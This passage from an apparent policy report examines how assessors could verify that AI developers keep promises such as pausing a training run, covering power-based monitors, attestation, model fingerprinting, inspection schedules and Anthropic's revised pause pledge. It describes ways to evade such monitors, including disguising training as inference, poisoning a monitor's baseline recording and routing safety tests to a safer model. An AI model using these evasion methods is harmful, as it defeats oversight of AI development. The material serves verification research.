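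An outside sensor avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish between training, answering queries and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

They then tried to disguise training as answering. For the disguise that was hardest to detect, they updated only a small part of the model and mixed those updates with ordinary answers. A classifier trained on other disguises caught it 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that checked for the brief dip in power during each update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises they tested slowed training by 28% to 69%, so even a successful one would delay the hidden run.

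Those classifiers learn from examples of training, but the monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses recordings of only the declared work and flags anything that looks different. On one H200 running a small model, it caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

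The weak point was the initial recording. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the part of the recording that set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one form of hidden training altogether. It raised no alarms on declared work that might have alerted the assessor to the fault. Testing the monitor with undisguised training would not have exposed the fault either, because it still flagged almost all of that training. The assessor would need to control both the probe and what runs during the recording.

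Putting a probe on every chip would be expensive, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied using a single meter for a whole facility. In a large training run, chips calculate and then exchange results about once a second, which makes the facility's power use rise and fall. In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The most effective disguise, varying the amount of work in each cycle, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still detected at least 87% of these runs over a day. In small training experiments, this disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. Nobody has yet tested the method on a real data centre, and other kinds of work can also produce the regular cycle it detects.

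These experiments mostly test whether a machine is training when its operator says it is not. An AI developer trains models all the time, and the March assurance rules out only one run and its continuations, so correctly detecting training at the developer's data centre with a meter would prove very little. The assessor could make the meter much more useful by asking the developer to leave the stopped run's 8,000 chips idle. At an assumed rental value of $2.50 per chip per hour, this would cost $480,000 a day, so the developer would have a fair reason to refuse.

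### Attestation and the pilots under way

With attestation, the chip signs a record of what it ran. This could be the most precise method, because the assessor does not have to guess from power or traffic. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that the security features of current chips are unlikely to be robust, and that hardware flaws may be impossible to repair after manufacture. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed about when chips could provide verification that rival states would trust, with estimates ranging from two years to never.

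Checking a company may not require that level of security. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran mutually inspected code on private data from several organisations. They used confidential computing, a chip feature that keeps data hidden while a program works on it. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets. The demonstration suggests that an assessor can test a model without seeing its weights, but it does not show that the developer has declared every model or run.

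Two larger pilots were under way in 2026, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, the engineering firm that hosted the H200 experiments, was building a system to re-run work from a rack of H200s with recording devices on the network. Lucid Computing was running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team was trying to defeat the checks and publishing both its failures and its successes. Because Amodo sells engineering in this field, readers should trust the attack team's findings more than the company's optimism.

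### Checking that the model inspected is the model in use

An assessor might test a cautious model while the developer's staff or customers use a more dangerous one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* suggests requiring proof that the code and weights being tested are the same as those used in training or deployment. With secure hardware, a program could compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested weights with one from the machines that serve users.

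The fingerprint should cover a model's standing instructions, the tools it can use and the filters that check its answers, as well as its weights, because all of these affect its behaviour. A mismatch may have an innocent explanation, since developers often store weights at lower precision to make a model cheaper to run. This changes the fingerprint even if the model behaves much the same.

The assessor can also take a random sample of answers recorded while the model was in use and check whether the inspected model reproduces them on a trusted computer. If 2% of the answers came from a different model, a sample of 200 would have about a 98% chance of including at least one. Small differences in how chips round numbers can change an answer, so the assessor must know how much variation is normal.

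*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a trick in which the developer's code sends questions about safety to a safer model. A sample of everyday questions would miss this, so the sample should also include questions that resemble a safety test. For models that only staff use, the sample has to come from the internal servers.

At the March developer, the assessor could fingerprint the saved weights on 1 March and again later. A match would show that nobody had altered that copy, but somebody could have continued the run from another copy. If the developer later releases a model, the assessor could compare its weights with the saved ones to see whether it was trained from them, though by then the run would have finished. This comparison can help because a continued model usually stays much closer to its starting point than an independently trained model would.

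### Spending and staff as evidence

A developer can set a budget or sign a contract before any chip starts work. In the March example, managers moved $30 million to training on 24 March, and 8,000 chips were already reserved from 14 April. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that money would pay for 8,000 chips for about 62 days. If the leaders said the money was only for the permitted tests, the assessor would have reason to doubt them, because an hour on all 8,000 chips would cost only $20,000. The money alone would not show whether the leaders meant to wait for approval, but a contract that let the developer cancel without charge until approval would suggest they did.

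Computing is easier to detect from spending when the developer rents the chips than when it already owns them. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours at the speed assumed earlier, so renting the chips would cost about $17 million. On the developer's own chips, the main extra cost would be electricity. If each chip and its cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the run would add less than $800,000 to an already large electricity bill. The added cost might be even lower if the developer took the chips from another project.

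Documents from outside companies are harder for the leadership to edit. Financial auditors often ask a bank to confirm a company's balance directly, and an AI assessor could similarly ask a cloud provider to confirm a developer's bookings. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a stricter arrangement where a developer must notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud provider checks that the developer has done so before providing the chips. This could give warning before a training run begins, but it would not work for a developer that used its own data centres or rented chips in a country outside the scheme. Some of the largest cloud companies also invest in the developers they serve, so their confirmation is not fully independent.

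The assessor can compare staffing with the plan too. A large run needs people on call day and night, so an overnight rota that begins on 14 April would be hard to reconcile with a run that has no restart date. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists cluster managers and finance and procurement staff among the people who might know about hidden computing. They may be worth interviewing, because someone who arranges a contract for chips needs to know the quantity and dates even if nobody has explained what the chips are for.

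### The March restart before it begins

Compute accounting on 25 March would correctly show no hidden run at the March developer. It would show the same at a developer whose leaders had not ordered a restart, so the result is not evidence for or against a gap between the assurance and the plan.

The first technical trace might appear by 10 April, when an engineer restores the saved weights and the files move across the network. If the developer has agreed to an automatic alert whenever anyone opens those files, the assessor could learn of the access within minutes, four days before the run starts. With only monthly accounts, the assessor would find nothing until after 30 April. By then the 8,000 chips could have been training for 17 days and done about 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

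Chips that are busy after 14 April might be continuing the stopped run, training a permitted smaller model or running a scientific simulation. The assessor cannot tell which from chip use alone, and needs to examine the code and the weights.

Some dangerous steps use hardly any compute. When an executive approves a release, computing use rises only once customers start using the model. An engineer can give a model access to the company's code by editing a permissions file. Removing a filter that checks the model's answers may even reduce the computing bill. Fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests might take eight chips ten hours, about two millionths of the fortnight's work in the 100,000-chip example. If the assurance concerns one of these steps, the assessor has to rely on release approvals, permission settings and the staff who can change them.

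## Why a clean inspection does not settle future intentions

An assessor who checks every release approval and permission setting on Monday cannot know what the leadership will decide on Tuesday. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each month of secretly dropping an assurance. If a perfect inspection finds no gap between the assurance and the developer's internal plans, the chance of a gap is zero that day. Without another inspection, that chance rises to about 6% after three months and 22% after a year.

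### How often to inspect

An assessor can still catch a changed decision if an inspection falls between the decision and the dangerous step. Suppose a developer needs 14 days to carry out a changed decision. Inspections come every 90 days, and each has a 60% chance of detecting a change that is under way. If the leaders are equally likely to change their minds on any day, then:

chance of catching the change beforehand = (14 ÷ 90) × 60% ≈ 9%

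With weekly inspections, two fall within the 14 days. The assessor has a 40% × 40% = 16% chance of missing the change both times, and so an 84% chance of catching it. The table gives the same calculation for other preparation times, including the 25 days between the March developer's directive and its planned restart.

| Time needed to carry out the decision | Inspections every 90 days | Every 30 days | Every 7 days |
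|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 2% | 6% | 26% |
| 14 days | 9% | 28% | 84% |
| 25 days | 17% | 50% | 96% |

The top row could describe a developer that has already reserved the chips and assembled the team.

The weekly figures of 84% and 96% assume that each inspection has an independent chance of success. If the leaders gave the order by telephone and nobody wrote it down, a second search of the records will fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose 60% of changed decisions leave evidence that any inspection would find and the other 40% leave none. Weekly inspections would catch 60% of the changed decisions, and daily inspections would do no better. The assessor would gain more by varying the method, for example by searching records one week and interviewing engineers the next.

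A discovery on the last day is also of little use. If the assessor needs three days to confirm a finding and alert somebody who can act on it, the chances in the 14-day case fall from 9% to 7% and from 84% to 74%. Daley (2026) makes the same point about AI treaties in *Proving the Negative*: inspectors who detect a forbidden training run only after somebody has trained and copied the model have provided "information, not a warning".

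No formula gives the right number of inspections, because somebody has to decide how much risk to accept. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept. The talks failed to produce a full ban, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

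Developers have a similar reason to resist frequent visits, since an assessor who comes 52 times a year will see more secrets than one who comes four times. Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying leads to restricted access, which leaves more doubt, which leads to demands for more access. Narrow weekly checks might avoid some of this. At the March developer, the assessor could look each week at the restart plan, the chip reservations and the list of people who can open the saved weights, and do the wider search only every third month.

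### Continuous monitoring, surprise visits and duties to report

For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, in the Soviet Union, and watched every truck that left the gate. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari use this case to introduce a study of 33 arms control treaties. They found that inspectors from international organisations used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors whom states sent to check each other. For AI, they recommend continuous monitoring of computing, with on-site inspections as a backstop. Their data describe what the treaties provided for, but not how many violations each method caught.

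The arrangement at Votkinsk worked because a missile had to leave through a gate. Similarly, carrying out a plan usually involves a few steps that nobody can skip, such as opening the saved weights or giving a job permission to run on thousands of chips. Automatic alerts at those steps would let the assessor learn of a restart without having to visit on the right day, but they also produce false alarms. If a system raises one on 2% of days, the assessor has about seven a year to investigate, which is manageable for one run but not for a hundred. Brundage and colleagues place continuous checking in their highest level of assurance, which they do not yet consider feasible.

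*Unannounced visits* keep the leaders from planning around the assessor's schedule. If they know when the assessor will come, they can issue a directive the day after a quarterly visit and finish 14 days later, long before the next one. The chance of detection then falls from 9% to zero. Surprise visits at the same average rate bring it back to about 9%. But if the assessor must request a building pass five days ahead, the leaders have five days to clear away evidence or bring the restart forward.

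*Duties to report changes* work best with honest developers. A leadership that wants to deceive the assessor will ignore the duty, but one that has changed its mind in good faith will probably comply, and its report will reach the assessor sooner than an inspection could find the change. The duty also makes failing to report a change a breach, so an engineer who knows of the directive can tell that the company has broken a rule.

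A developer needs to give notice of a change in its plans before acting on it. Anthropic promises in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to keep its safeguards in line with its latest risk report or to report noteworthy deviations, generally in the next report. Those reports appear every three to six months, so the public might learn of a change long after it mattered.

### How Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge

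Anthropic's policy is also the best-documented case of a developer openly changing its intentions. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements for them. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this promise perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. A footnote in the 2023 text added that dangerous models at other companies would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose a catastrophic risk.

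Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without the general pledge. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what other developers do from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in some circumstances. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also wait if its competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions apply. An assessor would have to check what Anthropic believed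 about its competitors, which is much harder than checking whether a listed safeguard is in place.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for its new policy. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a danger threshold, so the results were weak grounds for urging others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards required at the higher levels. The new policy adds that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace.

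Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) gives another reason for the change, which matters more to assessors. He writes that the old pledge distorted the company's risk assessments. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause that could badly damage the company, so he says there was enormous pressure to find that it had not. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict promise about future conduct can make the evidence about present risk less reliable. That is a serious objection to the old arrangement, but it is at least as good an argument for letting an outsider decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

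Critics were not persuaded. A comment under Karnofsky's post quoted one reader who had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments and was more saddened that Karnofsky seemed to be shirking responsibility on government regulation. Critics can also cite a footnote in which Anthropic reasoned that competition does not excuse danger. The footnote was about how to define the safety levels, but competition is now a large part of the company's case. METR had anticipated the problem in its 2023 proposal for such policies, which discussed what a careful developer should do if others rushed ahead.

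Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. He accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. That impression was natural, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also describes the earlier versions as committing Anthropic to pause.

METR's proposal would have let a developer continue in some circumstances if it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky considered keeping the old pledge until Anthropic needed such an exception, but decided against it because he expected the declaration to alarm nobody and to teach other developers that they could scrap commitments when they became inconvenient. He may be right about the public reaction, but an exception that forces the company to admit danger is more useful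 to anyone relying on the pledge than a rewrite that requires no such admission.

Anthropic can still pause without the pledge. Fortune (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training in the summer of 2026. It quoted a commentator known as Roon, who welcomed the pauses but wanted the next ones to come before any loss of control. The 2023 pledge was meant to stop development that early, before a model became too capable for its safeguards.

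### When the change began

Karnofsky writes that he first pushed for the new policy in February 2025, a year before it took effect. Anthropic restated the old commitment twice in the meantime. On 31 March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2 repeated the description on 14 May.

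These dates do not show that either statement was false. Karnofsky says when he was arguing for the change, but an employee's proposal is not company policy, and he does not say when the leadership decided to adopt it. Board papers could help an assessor narrow down that date, since Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the policy.

A reversal that takes a year should be much easier to detect than a restart that takes 14 days. If the assessor could read policy drafts, four quarterly inspections, each with an independent 60% chance of catching the reversal, would together have about a 97% chance. Deciding when to report it would be harder. Announcing in March 2025 that Anthropic was abandoning its pledge would probably have been a false alarm, and it might have discouraged staff from proposing any change, including good ones. It would be sensible to report the reversal when the leadership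 asks somebody to draft the new text.

Outsiders had no right to any warning. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect. If the company had promised 90 days' notice before weakening the pledge, the public would have known about the change by late November 2025.

The change log in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by 8 July, some of which added outside checks. According to Anthropic (2026), the April update let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the company's directors, request external reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Another update clarified that Anthropic can pause whenever it thinks fit, but this gives outsiders no assurance because any company can do the same.

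### How a sincere promise fails

Anthropic's leaders may have fully intended to keep their promise when they made it in 2023. By early 2026, Karnofsky writes, they saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to build the required protection in time without something like a pause, potentially for years. Keeping the promise, which had required fairly little sacrifice at first, was about to require a great deal.

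The March developer's intentions can change in the same way within three weeks. Suppose that on 1 March its leaders expect keeping the promise to delay them by four weeks, at $5 million a week, and breaking it to cost them $50 million in lost trust. Keeping it would cost $20 million, so they intend to keep it. By 20 March a rival has released a better model, and each week of delay costs $30 million. If approval is now likely to come four weeks after the earliest possible restart, waiting will cost $120 million. That is more than the $50 million they would lose by breaking the promise, so they issue the directive, even though they care about their reputation as much as before.

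Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*. An assessor who read the leaders' private messages on 1 March would have found an honest intention to wait. It would have been more useful to ask what could give the leaders a strong reason not to wait, such as a rival's release, a funding round or a contract with a deadline, and to check again as soon as one of those things happened.

Leaders also leave. A new chief executive may feel no duty to keep a predecessor's promise, and a board can replace a leader because that leader means to keep it.

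### Three lessons from weapons inspection

Weapons inspectors have dealt with changing and hidden intentions for decades. Their record contains some warnings, although companies differ from states in important ways.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the agency's inspectors originally concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq nearly developed a nuclear weapon despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system. Under newer agreements, inspectors can visit suspect sites more easily, often after a tip from a national intelligence service.

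Baker finds no known major failure under the strongest version of the system. But only a few known attempts at serious violations have tested it and its counterparts in other treaties, and nobody can count violations that have stayed secret.

An AI assessor who examines only declared data centres, or only the restart plan that the developer has logged, could repeat the mistake of nuclear inspectors who checked only declared sites. Chip suppliers, cloud companies and staff can tip off the assessor, as intelligence services do for nuclear inspectors. But a spoken decision is harder to detect than bomb-making, which requires uranium or plutonium, materials that are relatively rare and give off radiation. However, a company has no sovereignty, and a court can order it to give inspectors access.

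**The Soviet biological weapons programme.** The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons and took effect in 1975. It then secretly expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian medical research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the programme but had little proof of its scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, moved to the United States in 1992 and revealed much more about the programme. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had continued.

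The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no routine inspections. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues score arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensively they are verified. The convention gets 18.82, compared with 58.69 for START I, a treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. The exact figures depend on how the team weighted its criteria, but the gap is large. The Soviet case is therefore evidence about unverified promises, not about inspections. It also shows how long a large secret can last. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, but the decisive insider did not come forward until fourteen years after the treaty took effect.

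Biology is hard to inspect because, as Daley notes, a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Chips pose the same problem because the same cluster can run a permitted job or a forbidden one. But a company cannot imprison employees for talking, and they can resign without leaving their city, so disclosure should come sooner than it would from a state weapons program. It would have to come much sooner to help at the March developer, where the preparations take 25 days.

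Iraq told the United Nations in December 2002 that it had no banned weapons of mass destruction. It had lied to inspectors for years and lacked the records to prove that it had destroyed many of its weapons in 1991. UN inspectors found no stockpiles. In February 2003 their head, Hans Blix, warned against concluding that unaccounted-for weapons must exist, though he did not rule out that they did. The United States and its allies invaded the following month. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reported that Iraq had essentially destroyed its stockpiles in 1991.

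An honest developer could face a milder version of this problem. If it has misled an assessor before, people will doubt its true statements too. If it deletes the weights from a permitted test with nobody watching, it may later be unable to prove that it kept no copy. An easy remedy, if arranged in time, is for the assessor to witness the deletion and sign a record of it.

The Survey Group also concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended. It found no written plan, but his senior officials had understood his wishes from long acquaintance and occasional remarks. Iraq's statement about its weapons was therefore true while its leader's intentions were hostile, and inspectors who searched only documents would have been misled about his intentions.

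Many American officials wanted to remove Saddam Hussein whatever the inspectors found, whereas an AI developer's investors, customers and sometimes its assessors usually have reasons to hope for a clean report. False clearance is therefore probably the greater danger at a company. A false alarm about a training run would also be less serious than one about Iraq's weapons, since it will not start a war, though it may lose the developer money and trust.

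### Cheap talk, costly signals and binding commitments

Game theorists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it and is not bound by it. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same thing. For example, a developer that hopes for quick approval will usually tell the assessor truthfully where to find the safety tests. But cheap talk is nearly uninformative when a liar gains as much from being believed as an honest speaker does. Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-like access was close to cheap talk until contracts followed, because it named no assessor and no date.

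The March announcement is slightly better, since the developer would lose some trust by breaking it. SB 53 adds little, since its penalty would be trivial compared with the $120 million the leaders would save by restarting early.

A *costly signal* is an action that an insincere developer would find too expensive to copy. Suppose the March developer deposits $100 million with a bank and will lose the money if it restarts without approval. A developer certain to wait two months gives up only the interest, about $830,000 at 5% a year, while one that plans to restart in April expects to lose the whole deposit. If being believed is worth $20 million, only the honest developer will make the deposit.

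An expensive action is good evidence of a developer's intentions only if it costs a liar more than an honest developer. Moving 100 employees to safety work is expensive, but it costs about the same whether or not the leaders plan an early restart, so it is weak evidence about the restart. Leasing the run's 8,000 chips to another company until June is stronger evidence, because an honest developer collects rent while it waits, whereas one that plans to restart on 14 April has to find other chips.

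Even a costly signal shows only what the leaders intend on the day they send it. A *binding commitment* also changes what they will want to do later, or what they will be able to do. The deposit is both a signal and a commitment. Without it, the leaders restart on 20 March, because waiting costs them $120 million and restarting costs them $50 million in lost trust. With it, restarting costs them $150 million, so they wait. The deposit would fail if the rival's success raised the cost of waiting to $200 million, so its size should depend on how tempting a restart could become, not just how tempting it is today.

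| What makes reversal hard | At the March developer | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expense | The developer loses a $100 million deposit if it restarts without approval | The gain from restarting exceeds the deposit |
| Visibility | The developer publishes any restart date 30 days ahead, and its software refuses to start the run sooner | An administrator bypasses the software, or nobody acts on the warning |
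| Other people's consent | An outside trustee holds part of the key that unlocks the saved weights | The developer kept another copy, or the trustee gives in to pressure |

Anthropic's old pledge had some force of the first kind. Karnofsky says revising it took a very long time and a lot of effort, and he believes the policy led the company to build stronger protection against misuse than it otherwise would have. But the company could withdraw the pledge without any outsider's consent. The board had to approve the change, and board members feel much of the same commercial pressure as executives.

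Binding commitments reduce a developer's flexibility. Brundage observes that a decisive signal may require a developer to give up more flexibility than it can accept, and Karnofsky argues that firm promises about a fast-changing technology can commit a company to things that turn out not to help safety. The March developer might discover, for instance, that it can repair a dangerous flaw in the model only by training it further. Requiring the trustee's consent handles this better than a flat prohibition, because the trustee can unlock the weights for the repair, while the developer still cannot change course alone.

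### Whether anyone can verify an intention

Some scholars of international relations, including John Mearsheimer, argue that states can never be certain of one another's intentions. The argument applies at least as well to companies. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and a company's leaders may not share the same intentions, may misjudge their own, and can change their minds in a minute without leaving a trace. Better inspection does not solve this, because even an assessor with every document and a truthful chief executive would know only what the chief executive wants now.

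A clean inspection cannot establish a developer's future intentions with certainty, but few decisions need certainty. Banks lend money to people whose future intentions they cannot know, and they limit the risk by checking incomes, taking collateral and watching for missed payments. Daley reaches a similar conclusion about AI treaties. He writes that nobody will prove that a rival is not cheating, so the aim should be to detect serious cheating early enough to respond.

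An assessor should therefore usually care more about what a developer can do quickly and unseen than about what it wants. If the leaders cannot restart a paused training run for 30 days without everyone knowing, their private wishes matter much less during that time. Constraints are also easier to verify than intentions, because an assessor can test whether a lock works but not whether leaders will keep to a decision.

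Constraints have limits too. People can remove them, so the assessor has to keep checking that they still work and that the trustee still holds the key. Requiring outside consent for every change to a filter or a permission would also bring ordinary work to a halt. Evidence about intentions, such as a record of kept promises or a directive that leaves out the assessor, still helps to decide which constraints are worth the burden.

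At the March developer, an assessor who concentrates on intentions might interview the leaders on 1 March and correctly believe them. The leaders then change their minds on 20 March, which leaves the assessor 25 days to find out. With quarterly visits, the chance of finding out in that time is 17%.

Suppose instead that the developer encrypted the only copy of the saved weights on 1 March and that a trustee holds part of the key. The leaders issue the same directive on 20 March. When an engineer tries to restore the weights, the trustee refuses and tells the assessor. The assessor learns of the attempt without having had to work out what the leaders wanted. The leaders could still train a comparable model from scratch. If that took 120 days, even quarterly inspections would have about a 68% chance of detecting the training before it finished.
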